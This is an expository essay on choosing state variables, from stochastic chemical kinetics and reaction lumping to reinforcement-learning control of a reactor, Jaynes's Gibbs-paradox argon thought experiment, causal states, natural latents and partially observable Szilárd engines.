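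The master equation covers every possible combination of counts, so it can rarely be solved. In *A General Method for Numerically Simulating the Stochastic Time Evolution* (1976), Gillespie showed how to generate one random history at a time. Suppose three molecules of A and two of B remain, and that each A reacts at a rate of 1 per hour and each B at 3 per hour. The total rates for each kind, called propensities, are 3 × 1 = 3 for A and 2 × 3 = 6 for B, or 9 per hour combined. The program draws a random waiting time that averages a ninth of an hour, then chooses an A with probability 3/9 or a B with probability 6/9. It converts one molecule of that kind, recalculates the propensities and repeats. Over many runs, the results follow the same probabilities as the master equation.

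If the reaction is faster than the stirring, location matters again, and the modeller may have to divide the vessel into regions and count the molecules in each. The model includes only the reactions the modeller lists. *Learning reduced kinetic Monte Carlo models of complex chemistry from molecular dynamics* takes its reactions and their rates from a simulation that follows individual atoms, then uses them in Gillespie's much simpler method, so the simpler simulation cannot produce a reaction that did not occur in the detailed one.

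### From counts to concentrations

If ten molecules each have an even chance of having reacted, five remain on average, but there is about a one-in-three chance that three or fewer, or seven or more, remain. With 6 × 10²⁰ molecules, the number remaining typically deviates from half by four parts in a hundred billion. The chemist can then replace the counts with concentrations and the master equation with deterministic rate equations, such as d[A]/dt = −k[A]. *Parallel in Time Simulation of Multiscale Stochastic Chemical Kinetics* (2008) describes two intermediate steps. One simulates many reactions at once, and the other treats the counts as continuous quantities subject to random noise. Dropping the noise from the second gives the rate equations.

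When there are few molecules, rate equations can get even the average count wrong. Gillespie (1977) warned in *Stochastic Simulation of Coupled Chemical Reactions* that they are sure to give correct averages only for very simple linear systems. For example, if three molecules can react only in pairs, two will react and the third will be left without a partner. The count always ends at one, but the rate equation predicts that it falls to zero.

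Living cells often hold only a few copies of a molecule. *Approximation and inference methods for stochastic biochemical kinetics* (Schnoerr, Sanguinetti and Grima, 2016) describes an experiment in which Elowitz and colleagues gave *E. coli* two genes with identical controls, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and one for a yellow one. Chance in the timing of individual reactions should affect each colour separately. Differences between cells, such as in their supply of ribosomes (the structures that build proteins), should make both colours brighter or dimmer together. Elowitz and colleagues found substantial variation of both kinds.

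Counts deal with the first kind but not necessarily the second. If a model's state holds only the counts for one gene and its protein, a cell with many ribosomes will keep making more protein than the model predicts, so its past output will help predict its future output. The modeller has to add the ribosomes or accept a state that is not quite Markov. Rate equations do even worse for such cells, because they predict the same outcome for every cell that starts with the same concentrations. Schnoerr and colleagues note that genetically identical cells in the same surroundings can develop into functionally different types by chance.

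### When two isomers can count as one

Back in the litre flask, the counts are so large that concentrations are enough, and the remaining question is whether the chemist needs to track A and B separately. If both react at the same rate k, their total N obeys

dN/dt = −k[A] − k[B] = −kN

and the total is all that anyone needs to predict the future total.

Now suppose that A reacts at 1 per hour and B at 3 per hour, that neither turns into the other, and that the flask starts with 500 micromoles of each. The total at first falls at the average rate, 2 per hour. But B disappears faster, so the mixture becomes richer in the slower isomer. After t hours the effective rate is

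(e⁻ᵗ + 3e⁻³ᵗ) / (e⁻ᵗ + e⁻³ᵗ)

which is about 1.24 after one hour. By then, 184 micromoles of A and 25 of B remain, 209 in all. Compare a second flask that someone has just filled with equal amounts of A and B, also 209 micromoles in all. An hour later the first flask holds 69 micromoles and the second 44. The totals were the same and nobody intervened, so the total alone does not have the Markov property.

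A chemist who can measure only the total can complete the description in two ways. If the flask is known to have started with equal amounts, a clock is enough, because the time since the start fixes the ratio of A to B. Otherwise the chemist can measure the total twice. A fall from 1,000 to 209 in an hour is possible only if the flask began with 500 of each, just as two readings of a pole's angle reveal its velocity. If both rates were 1 per hour, the second reading would be 37% of the first whatever the mixture, so it would not reveal the ratio. In this example, then, the total is a valid state exactly when measuring it over time cannot distinguish the isomers. *Asymptotology of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2009) credits Coxson and Bischoff with working out the general relationship between lumping and observability, the part of Kalman's theory about what an observer can learn from a system's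 outputs.

Tracking the total can also be enough when the isomers interconvert quickly. Suppose A turns into B, and B into A, at 100 per hour. Whatever the starting mixture, the two isomers reach nearly equal amounts within two minutes, and from then on the total falls at about 1.99 per hour. Esposito (2018) gives the general version in *Stochastic thermodynamics under coarse-graining*. The equation for lumped states usually depends on how probability is spread inside each lump, but it becomes self-contained, to a good approximation, if the states inside each lump equilibrate much faster than the lumps exchange probability. If both isomers are consumed at the same rate, the lumping is exact however slowly they interconvert.

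The total amount of A and B may be the wrong state even when its current value is enough to predict its future values. Suppose both isomers react with a rate constant of 1 per hour, but only A is toxic, and an operator may not empty the flask until it contains 25 micromoles of A or less. One flask holds 184 micromoles of A and 25 of B, and another holds 25 of A and 184 of B. Their totals are equal now and will stay equal, but the operator can empty the second flask immediately and must wait two hours to empty the first. The total therefore meets the transition condition in the test for an information state but fails the reward condition.

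### The condition of Wei and Kuo

This problem is an old one in oil refining. Petroleum contains so many hydrocarbons that refiners sort them into a few classes, such as paraffins and aromatics, and model the classes. In 1969 the chemical engineers Wei and Kuo worked out when such a grouping is exact for reactions in which each molecule reacts on its own. The rate equations are then dx/dt = Kx, where x lists the concentrations and K is a matrix of rate constants. A lumping replaces x with a shorter list y = Tx. As Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lumping of reaction networks*, it is exact if and only if multiplying any row of T by K gives a weighted sum of the rows of T. In other words, there must be a smaller matrix K̂ such that

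TK = K̂T

The lumped concentrations then follow dy/dt = K̂y, which does not involve x. If each lump is the sum of a group of substances, the condition is easier to check: any two substances in the same group must turn into substances in every other group at the same total rate. A and B turn only into C, so they can share a group only if their rates are equal.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell had used the same condition, called lumpability, for Markov chains. Two states can share a lump if they have the same total probability of moving to each of the other lumps. The walker's distance from 0 meets this condition. *Stochastic lumping analysis for linear kinetics* (2015) uses the word "memory" for the loss of the Markov property when the lumping is inexact.

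Eilertsen and colleagues prove that exact linear lumpings are scarce for the usual kinds of reaction. If the rate constants can take any values in some range, the only lumpings that always work are obvious ones that drop substances that are never reactants or keep totals that the reactions conserve. For the isomers, that means dropping C or tracking A + B + C. More useful lumpings require special rate constants, such as equal ones. Near those values, the error stays small over a limited time. If A and B react at 1.00 and 1.05 per hour, a chemist who uses 1.025 for A + B will be at most about 2.5% off after an hour.

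Reaction rates rise with temperature, and more steeply for reactions with a higher activation energy, the energy molecules need to react. Suppose A and B react equally fast at 60 °C, with activation energies of 50 and 80 kilojoules per mole. Heating the flask to 80 °C multiplies A's rate by about 2.8 and B's by about 5.1. The total of A and B is therefore a valid state for an operator who keeps the flask at 60 °C, but not for one who may heat it.

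### Finding the groups automatically

A modern model of a cell may involve hundreds of substances, too many to check every grouping by hand. *Exact maximal reduction of stochastic reaction networks by species lumping* (Cardelli, Perez-Verona and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find the groups by computer, for mixtures in which the number of molecules of each substance matters. The ordinary test for lumpability requires a list of every possible combination of these counts, which may be infinite. The paper's test, called species equivalence, uses only the list of reactions. If a grouping passes, the total count in each group has exactly the same probabilities as in the full model.

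One example is a protein with n sites, each of which can gain or lose a phosphate group. A full model needs 2ⁿ kinds of protein, one for each pattern of occupied sites. If every site gains phosphate at the same rate and loses it at the same rate, only the number of occupied sites matters, so ten sites need 11 groups instead of 1,024. However, the smaller model no longer shows what happens to a particular site. In *Evaluation, Reduction, and Approximation of Dynamical Systems and Networks with ERODE*, Cardelli, Squillace and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of equal rates "rather restrictive and often unrealistic" for a similar two-site molecule, and their software can now also look for approximate groupings. Some groupings don't require equal rates. In a published model of a signalling process in nerve cells, the 2021 method reduced 155 substances to 75, even though the reactions that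 produced the merged substances had different rates.

The method starts from a grouping that the modeller chooses. It checks the condition, splits any group whose members fail it, and repeats until no group needs splitting. To track a substance of interest separately, such as the toxic isomer, the modeller puts it in its own group at the start. Otherwise, the result can be exact but useless. For an epidemic model in which people only move between infected and susceptible, the method merged everyone into one group because the total population never changes. That total can be predicted perfectly, but it doesn't show how many people are infected.

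In *A large-scale assessment of exact lumping of quantitative models*, Perez-Verona, Tribastone and Vandin (2021) applied five related methods to models from BioModels, a public collection of biological models. About 64% of the models shrank under at least one method. This is compatible with the proof that useful lumpings are scarce, because published models often give several reactions the same rate constant, and some of the reductions may be obvious. For three of the methods, the researchers started with all the substances in a single group, because the files do not record which ones the modellers cared about. They acknowledge that this may merge substances that a modeller wants to observe. The share of models with a useful reduction is therefore probably lower than 64%.

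### Controlling a tank whose concentration nobody measures

Industrial plants often use a continuously stirred tank reactor. Fresh reactant flows in, the mixture flows out at the same rate, and a coolant runs through a jacket around the tank. Thermometers are cheap and fast, while measuring a concentration often means taking a sample to a laboratory. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) therefore treats a reactor with noisy or missing measurements as a POMDP. The missing measurements vary from plant to plant. In the simulated plastics reactor of *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), the agent receives noisy readings of the temperature and the concentrations of the raw material and the product. It gets no reading of the concentration of the initiator, the chemical that starts the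 reaction, although it controls how fast the initiator flows in. An agent that kept a record of its recent flow settings could estimate how much initiator was in the tank.

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen et al., 2026) simulates a tank of about seven cubic metres. The controller receives only the temperatures of the tank and the jacket, and it sets a valve. The concentration is not measured. The temperature of the incoming feed varies randomly around 66 °C, typically by about 2.8 °C.

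Temperature contains information about concentration because the reaction gives off heat. With the constants in this simulation, a tank at 88 °C with one kilomole of reactant per cubic metre would warm by about 2.5 °C a minute from the reaction alone. A concentration 10% higher would raise that to about 3.0 °C a minute. An engineer who knows how much heat the feed and the coolant add or remove can therefore calculate the concentration from the warming rate. But a feed 2.8 °C warmer than usual adds about 0.18 °C a minute, the same as 3.6% more reactant would. The controller measures neither the feed temperature nor the concentration, so a single reading of the warming rate is not enough to distinguish a warmer feed from a higher concentration.

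According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), control engineers usually deal with such ambiguity by estimating a belief about the hidden state, for instance with a Kalman filter. Reinforcement learning more often summarises the history directly, by stacking recent readings or training a recurrent network. Zhuo and colleagues' agent instead learned a function f that maps the two current temperatures to a valve setting, with no memory and no estimate of the concentration. Its reward still depended on the concentration, because the penalty was the square of the valve opening plus a million times the square of the concentration's deviation from a target. The large weight makes sense because the deviations were only about a thousandth of a unit.

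In operation, a conventional controller keeps one number, the valve setting minus f, close to zero. This is the fourth level of description, at which the operator watches a quantity chosen so that holding it steady keeps the process near its best. The choice of quantity mattered a good deal:

| Quantity held steady | Mean reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valve setting minus f, with f learned by reinforcement | −0.84 | 0.72 |
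| Valve setting minus f, with f fitted to steady conditions | −0.90 | 1.37 |
| Jacket temperature | −3.23 | 4.82 |

Most of the gain over a fixed jacket temperature came from combining the valve setting with both temperatures, which the older method of fitting f already did. Reinforcement learning improved the average only slightly but made the results steadier. On the same temperature readings, its output varied by about 0.005 of the valve's range, compared with 0.05 for the older method. The comparison did not include an agent that received the concentration or one that stored earlier temperatures, so it does not show how much the missing information reduced performance.

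The agent can act without the concentration but needs it to learn, because each update uses a reward that depends on it. Zhuo and colleagues also moved their trained agent to a slightly smaller tank (6.90 cubic metres instead of 7.08) and let it continue learning there, which worked better than training a new agent from scratch. A simulator can provide the concentration for these updates, but a real plant would have to keep sampling the tank or estimating the concentration until the agent stopped learning.

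## Thermodynamics: two kinds of argon and the work of mixing

The temperature that the tank's controller relied on is a property of the whole mixture, since a single molecule doesn't have a temperature. Thermodynamics uses only quantities of this kind. It grew out of the practical question of how much work an engine can get from heat, which it can answer without mentioning molecules.

A mole of argon gas contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. Its microstate consists of three numbers for each atom's position and three for its velocity, about 3.6 × 10²⁴ in all. Its thermodynamic state is a macrostate that three numbers can specify, such as the amount of gas, its temperature and its volume. The pressure then follows from the gas law PV = nRT, where n is the number of moles and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. The physicist Edwin Jaynes wrote in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992) that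 experimenters seldom use more than four such quantities for any system.

### Counting the microstates

A vast number of microstates share each macrostate, and entropy measures how many:

S = k log W

Here W is the number of microstates, log is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. (Positions and velocities vary continuously, so W is strictly a volume in the space of possible microstates.) Suppose that a mole of gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature. Each of its N atoms now has twice as many places to be, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and the entropy rises by

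k log 2ᴺ = Nk log 2 = nR log 2 ≈ 5.8 J/K

Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of W, so a small rise in entropy can correspond to an enormous increase in W. In Jaynes's example, a rise equivalent to a millionth of a calorie of heat at room temperature multiplies W by a number with more than 400 trillion digits.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out processes that lower the total entropy. In an earlier paper, *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), Jaynes derives it from what an experimenter can control. Suppose an experimenter prepares a gas in a macrostate with W₀ microstates and insulates it from heat. Each time the experimenter repeats the preparation, the gas starts in a different one of these microstates. Under the laws of motion, two different microstates never evolve into the same one, so the gas can end in W₀ different microstates. If the experiment always ends in the same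 macrostate, that macrostate must contain at least these W₀ microstates, so its entropy is no lower than the entropy at the start. Jaynes adds that W₀ can be read as either the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate or the limit of the experimenter's control over it.

### Mixing two gases

Now suppose that a partition divides a container in half, with half a mole of argon on the left and half a mole of neon on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads into twice its former volume, and the entropy again rises by 5.8 J/K. More generally, if a fraction f of the gas is of the first kind and occupies the same fraction of the container, the increase is

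ΔS = −nR [ f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f) ]

Only the proportions appear in this formula, so helium and neon would give the same result as argon and neon. The entropy increases by 5.8 J/K however similar the two gases are, as long as they differ. If both halves contain argon, the entropy doesn't change.

Physicists call this the Gibbs paradox, after J. Willard Gibbs, who discussed it in the 1870s. Textbooks usually resolve it with quantum theory, on the grounds that exchanging two identical atoms is not a real event. Jaynes argues that Gibbs had already explained it by considering what it means to put the gases back as they were. For argon and neon, this means returning all the argon to the left and all the neon to the right, which takes work. With argon on both sides, sliding the partition back in is enough. Many atoms will have changed sides, but the original thermodynamic state did not specify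 which atoms were where.

To show that the issue is more than verbal, Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2. They are identical except that only A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet. By chance, a partitioned container has half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right. A physicist who removes the partition finds the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, and concludes that the entropy of mixing is zero. This conclusion correctly predicts every measurement the physicist can make, so it is not an error.

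After the discovery of whifnium, physicists can fill the two halves with different kinds on purpose, and they assign an increase of 5.8 J/K to the mixing. The atoms may follow exactly the same paths as they did before the discovery. What has changed is that someone can now get work out of the process by carrying it out differently:

1. The physicist places a whifnium piston beside the partition and removes the partition.
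2. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net force.
3. A1 cannot pass through. It pushes the piston slowly to the right, expanding from half the container to the whole, while heat from the surroundings keeps the gas at 300 K.

The expansion of A1 yields n₁RT log 2 = 0.5 × 8.314 × 300 × 0.693, or about 0.86 kJ of work. A2 spreads uncontrolled in the second step, so it yields no work. The physicist needs a second piston, which lets only A1 through and moves to the left, to recover that half as well. The two pistons together yield TΔS = 300 × 5.76, about 1.7 kJ, which would lift a 70 kg person 2.5 metres. The energy comes from the heat of the surroundings, since the argon has the same energy before and after.

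The test for an information state leads to the same conclusion. A physicist without the pistons can predict how much work the argon can do from its amount, temperature and volume. Those three quantities are not enough for a physicist with the pistons, who can get 1.7 kJ of work from an unmixed container and none from a mixed one, even when all three are the same. The new action makes a new variable relevant, as the ability to heat the flask did for the two isomers. But a physicist who owns the pistons and doesn't use them can still treat argon as a single gas. Jaynes calls the story only slightly fanciful. The discovery of isotopes was similar, and textbook writers were confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing them.

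### How to fake a violation of the second law

Anyone who controls a variable that others don't know about can play a trick on them. Suppose that two people watch the argon mix, first freely and then with the pistons in place. One believes there is a single kind of argon and the other knows that there are two. They calculate these changes in entropy, in joules per kelvin:

| Experiment and observer | Argon | Surroundings | Total |
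|---|---|---|---|
| Free mixing, one kind of argon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free mixing, two kinds | +5.8 | 0 | +5.8 |
| Pistons, one kind | 0 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Pistons, two kinds | +5.8 | −5.8 | 0 |

In the third row, the first observer sees a violation of the second law, because 1.7 kJ of heat leaves the surroundings and turns entirely into work while the argon ends up just as it began. The second observer sees an ordinary reversible process, since pushing the pistons back would use up the 1.7 kJ of work, separate the two kinds of argon and return the heat to the surroundings.

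The trick works only once with the same gas, because after the argon has mixed, the pistons produce no work until someone uses 1.7 kJ of work to separate it. A suspicious observer could therefore ask to see the trick repeated. The temperature, pressure and volume would be the same as before the first attempt, but the result would be different, so the observer could infer that those three quantities leave something out.

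The second observer's description may also be incomplete. Jaynes supposes that A2 itself comes in two kinds, which a third person knows how to separate, and so on without end. On this view, the second law should be limited to the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define the macrostate. An experimenter who seems to have done so should look for an uncontrolled variable before claiming a violation. The law is still testable, because the experimenter has to find that variable and show that it accounts for the missing entropy.

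### Does entropy depend on the observer?

Jaynes concludes that entropy, unlike mass or energy, is not a property of the microstate. Two experimenters can correctly assign different entropies to the same atoms in the same positions if they choose different variables. In his 1965 paper's example, one experimenter describes a crystal of Rochelle salt by its temperature and pressure, and another by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. Each finds an entropy that is a function of the chosen variables, so asking for "the" entropy of the crystal is meaningless until someone specifies the variables.

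McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, restates the argument for students and teachers, who seem largely to have forgotten it. The paper emphasises a point from the 1965 paper that would also have fit the argon story, that one physical system corresponds to many thermodynamic systems. The container of argon is one physical system. Treating it as one gas or as two gives two thermodynamic systems, so their entropies don't conflict. McGlynn says that the choice between them may reflect an experimenter's knowledge, means or wishes. A physicist who had read about A1 and A2 but had no piston would have the knowledge but not the means to get work from the difference.

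Jaynes often stressed knowledge and described the entropy of mixing as human information. The statistician Cosma Rohilla Shalizi and the physicist Cristopher Moore think this gets the physics wrong. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, they argue that it would imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) similarly object that nobody's beliefs can explain why heat flows from hot to cold, since it does so in distant stars and did so before there were people.

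They also describe a closed room with a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. After ten minutes, the room's entropy is high if the heater was on and low if it was off. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely, and who takes entropy to measure that uncertainty, will calculate a value about halfway between, which is wrong in both cases.

These objections count against the idea that entropy is a person's uncertainty. They are much weaker against the argon argument, which is about the choice of variables. Once an experimenter chooses to describe a glass of water by its temperature and the amount of ice in it, the ice melts at the same rate no matter who is looking. If the room's temperature is one of the chosen variables, the room's entropy is either high or low, even if nobody has read the thermometer.

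Goldstein and colleagues partly agree with Jaynes. They define a system's entropy by counting the microstates that look macroscopically the same as its actual one, and they admit that different physicists may choose different macroscopic variables. They consider this freedom limited and usually unproblematic, and suggest that it matters less as the number of particles grows. That is plausible when the choice is how finely to measure the energy, but not for the argon, where the disputed entropy grows from 5.8 J/K for one mole to 5,800 J/K for a thousand.

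### States that predict themselves

Shalizi and Moore define macrostates by starting with what an observer can measure and wants to predict. These measurements sort the microstates into groups. If past measurements still help to predict future ones once the current group is known, the groups are too coarse, and the observer must divide them further. The macrostates are the coarsest groups that distinguish all the original measurements and have the Markov property. The observer chooses the measurements, but the system's dynamics determine how far to divide the groups.

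To construct such groups, they use causal states. Two histories of measurements belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

Knowing the causal state is as good for prediction as knowing the whole history, and no coarser grouping of histories predicts as well. The causal states also have the Markov property, even when the original measurements don't.

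The present pressure, volume and temperature identify the causal state of an ideal gas near equilibrium, but the present magnetic field does not identify the causal state of a ferromagnet such as iron. An iron bar that has been in a strong northward field stays magnetized northward after the field is gone, while one that has been in a strong southward field stays magnetized southward, so the two bars respond differently to the same new field. An observer can predict the response from the record of past fields or, equivalently, from the present field and the bar's magnetization. This is like choosing between storing two readings of the pole's angle and installing a velocity sensor.

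Shalizi and Moore point out that a suitable sensor may not exist, in which case the observer has to rely on the record. Jaynes discussed such a case in 1965. In the spin-echo experiment, a sample with no measurable magnetization always develops a large one by itself a little later. This happens because the experimenter had applied a series of pulses that left the atomic nuclei in an unusual arrangement, which the total magnetization doesn't reveal. Jaynes's 1965 version of the second law therefore covers only processes that start from complete thermal equilibrium. In practice, this means that the sample has sat undisturbed for long enough, which is a fact about its past.

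Measurements can also record too much. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals tend to line up, and an observer might record which way they point. But the rods have no head or tail, so "up" and "down" describe the same arrangement. The causal states merge these two descriptions, as |x| merged the walker's two sides.

The resulting state need not be small. In a spin glass, a disordered magnet, the atoms' magnetic moments can settle into very many arrangements, some of which last for geological ages. Shalizi and Moore think an observer can still do without a history, but only by tracking the probability of each reachable arrangement. Physicists who take this approach speak of "a macroscopic number of macroscopic degrees of freedom."

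When the temperature, pressure and number of atoms of a cubic centimetre of argon are fixed, only its energy fluctuates. Shalizi and Moore calculate that specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the microstate even a nanosecond later. They say that thermodynamics "emerges" from the motion of the atoms in the sense that its variables are functions of the microstate, but a larger share of the information in them helps to predict their own future.

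Shalizi and Moore's procedure gives the same answer as Jaynes's for the two kinds of argon. An observer who measures only temperature, pressure and volume never needs to distinguish A1 from A2. One who also measures the work done by a whifnium piston will find that the same temperature, pressure and volume can yield different amounts of work, and will have to add the composition of each half to the description. Both accounts leave the choice of what to measure to the observer. They differ in how they describe the result, since Jaynes describes entropy as information and Shalizi and Moore describe macrostates as facts about the dynamics, relative to a set of measurements.

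Shalizi and Moore can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems whose microscopic parts have nothing in common, and as far as they know, nobody else can either.

### Would other minds choose the same variables?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed that such variables are useful to almost any observer. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against this natural abstraction hypothesis, describes it as the claim that many kinds of cognitive systems will converge on the same low-dimensional summaries of what matters for prediction. Supporters hope that this convergence would make an AI system's concepts easier for people to understand.

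Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. A latent is a variable that an agent uses in its model but doesn't observe directly. It is natural over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the two parts are independent, so learning about one tells the agent nothing more about the other.
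- **Redundancy:** the agent can work out the latent from either part alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas contains enough atoms for an agent to work out the temperature very precisely. Once the agent knows the temperature, learning the motions of the atoms in one chunk gives it almost no information about the motions in a distant chunk. An isolated gas also has a natural latent across time, which is its energy. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* takes the two parts to be the microstates of the gas at two widely separated moments. The energy is the same at both, but chaotic motion has scrambled the other details in between.

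Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of computing her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is natural, either part alone reveals it, so it is information that the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must include hers. Conversely, Bob might use the whole of the first part as his latent, or the whole of the second, so Alice can be sure of computing hers from his only if each part alone reveals it.

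The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, an agent flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then a thousand times more, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side it was. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about this by at most about 0.12 bits.

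None of this shows that minds converge. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research by Lang, Chan and Jenner, distinguishes the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The theorem is part of the mathematical account. It applies only to agents that already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and many systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect that agents with limited capacity will often settle on natural latents where these exist, but they offer this as an intuition.

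They cite three kinds of evidence for convergence. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks contain features that people can interpret. Researchers have also merged different networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that networks increasingly represent the world in similar ways. This is real evidence of convergence, but these minds have a lot in common. The networks learn from text, code and photographs that people produced with human instruments, on subjects that interested them. The similarity could come from the shared data as easily as from the structure of the world, and systems trained on very different measurements would be a better test.

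In the argon example, the natural latent depends on what an agent can measure and how the system is divided into parts. Suppose that a technician tosses a coin for each half of the container to decide whether to fill it with A1 or A2, and that the partition conducts heat. Temperature is then a natural latent between the two halves, but the kind of argon is not, because knowing the kind on the left gives no information about the kind on the right. Yet the owner of the pistons needs to know both kinds, since two different kinds can yield 1.7 kJ of work and two matching ones yield none. If an agent instead compares two chunks from the same half, the kind of argon becomes part of the natural latent, but only if the agent can tell A1 from A2.

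## An engine that must infer what it cannot observe

Before putting the two argon pistons in place, their owner has to know which kind of argon is on which side. Recording this takes energy, but a negligible amount compared with the 1.7 kJ gained. In an engine that runs on a single gas particle, recording can take as much energy as the engine produces. The agent that controls such an engine has a new reason to leave things out of its memory, because everything it remembers uses energy.

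### Szilárd's engine

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that gets work from heat by watching individual molecules. In 1929 Leo Szilárd replaced the demon with a machine. *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines* (Still and Daimer, 2021) describes the machine's cycle. A box containing one particle sits in surroundings at temperature T.

1. The machine slides a thin divider into the middle of the box, which takes no work if it does so slowly.
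2. It measures where the particle is and records which side is empty.
3. The particle bounces against the divider and pushes it slowly into the empty side, lifting a weight. Heat from the surroundings keeps the temperature constant.
4. The machine pulls out the divider, and the cycle starts again.

A one-particle gas that expands slowly from volume V₁ to V₂ does kT ln(V₂/V₁) of work on average. Here the volume doubles, so each cycle yields up to kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. On this account, the engine would turn heat from its surroundings into work indefinitely, which would violate the second law.

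This account leaves out the record of which side the particle is on, which has to last until the divider has finished moving. A simple memory is a second box with one particle in it. To record the side, the machine squeezes this second particle into the left or right half of its box. This takes at least as much work as the engine produces, kT ln 2. At the end of the cycle, the machine releases the memory particle and recovers none of that work.

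In general, the minimum energy required for a record M of a reading X is kT × I(M, X). The mutual information I(M, X) measures how much the record reveals about the reading. It is the average of ln[p(m | x)/p(m)], measured in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Many physicists attribute this energy requirement to erasing the old record rather than writing the new one. Still and Daimer show that a designer can shift the requirement between these two steps by changing the memory's proportions, but the minimum total stays the same.

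### A finer record that earns less

The engine does worse if it records more than which side is empty. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) considers a machine that records which third of the box the particle is in. The three regions are equally likely, so the record requires kT ln 3 of work, or about 1.58 kT ln 2. But a particle in the middle third may be on either side of the divider, so the machine can extract work only two times out of three. It extracts two thirds of kT ln 2 on average, for a net loss of about 0.92 kT ln 2 per cycle. If the machine records quarters instead, it can extract the full kT ln 2 every cycle, because each quarter lies on one side of the divider. But the record then takes two bits, which require 2 kT ln 2 of work, so the net loss is kT ln 2.

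The loss keeps growing as the divisions get finer. Recording the microstate of Shalizi and Moore's cubic centimetre of argon would take at least 1.9 joules at 300 K, about twelve times the total kinetic energy of its atoms.

Which information is worth recording depends on the equipment that extracts the work, as it did with the whifnium piston. In one example, Still imagines a second divider, fixed in place at right angles to the first. Which side of it the particle is on is reliable information, but no action can use it. The particle's exact position is also useless, because the particle will have moved before the expansion begins. The only relevant variable in Szilárd's engine is which side of the movable divider is empty. An engine at a single temperature must waste at least kT times the irrelevant information in its record, as Still proves.

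### A tilted divider

In Szilárd's original engine, the sensor provides the information the engine needs, which is which side of the divider is empty. Still and Daimer tilt the divider so that the sensor no longer always provides this. It still measures only the particle's horizontal position, x. Near the left or right wall, x is enough to determine which side is empty, but in the middle, a particle at the same x could be above or below the sloping divider. Even a perfect measurement of x would leave this uncertainty, because it doesn't include the particle's height.

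The engine is a small POMDP:

| Part of a POMDP | In the tilted engine |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Which side of the divider is empty |
| Observation | The particle's horizontal position |
| Agent state | The record in memory |
| Action | Which way the divider moves, and how far |
| Reward | The work from the expansion, minus the cost of the record |

If the box is one unit wide and the uncertain region has width c, centred on x = 0, the probability that the left side is empty is

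1/2 + x/c

inside that region, and 0 or 1 outside it. This probability is the agent's belief state. When the divider runs from corner to corner, at 45°, c is 1 and almost every reading leaves some doubt. A particle seen a quarter of the way from the centre towards the right-hand edge of the box, at x = 0.125, gives a probability of only 0.625.

An agent that is unsure which side the particle is on shouldn't push the divider all the way, because if it has guessed wrong it will be compressing the particle into zero volume. It does best to leave a fraction of the box equal to its probability of error. Suppose the agent records only whether x was left or right of centre. At 45° it then guesses wrong a quarter of the time, so it lets the favoured side expand from half the box to three quarters. It gains kT ln 1.5 of work when it is right and loses kT ln 2 when it is wrong, for an average gain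 of 0.19 kT ln 2. The record still takes kT ln 2 of work, so about 81% of the information in it is useless.

The exact belief would be an information state if memory required no energy. But in the uncertain region every x gives a different belief, so recording the belief exactly would take an unlimited amount of energy. The agent has to give up some of the work it could extract to reduce the energy it uses for memory.

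### When remembering pays

At a single temperature the best choice is to remember nothing, because the relevant information in a record never exceeds the total. Still and Daimer therefore let the agent write its record at temperature T and extract work at a higher temperature T′. (The machine heats the gas by compressing the insulated box and cools it afterwards by letting the box expand again, and the work in these two steps cancels.) With U for the side that is empty, the net work is

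kT′ × I(M, U) − kT × I(M, X)

so the ratio T′/T sets the value of a relevant bit compared with the price of storing any bit. With the divider at 45°, no record pays until T′ is about three times T. The simple left-or-right record doesn't break even until the ratio reaches 5.3. Still and Daimer searched deterministic records of other shapes as well, and found that they needed a ratio about 1.75 times as high as the best record did.

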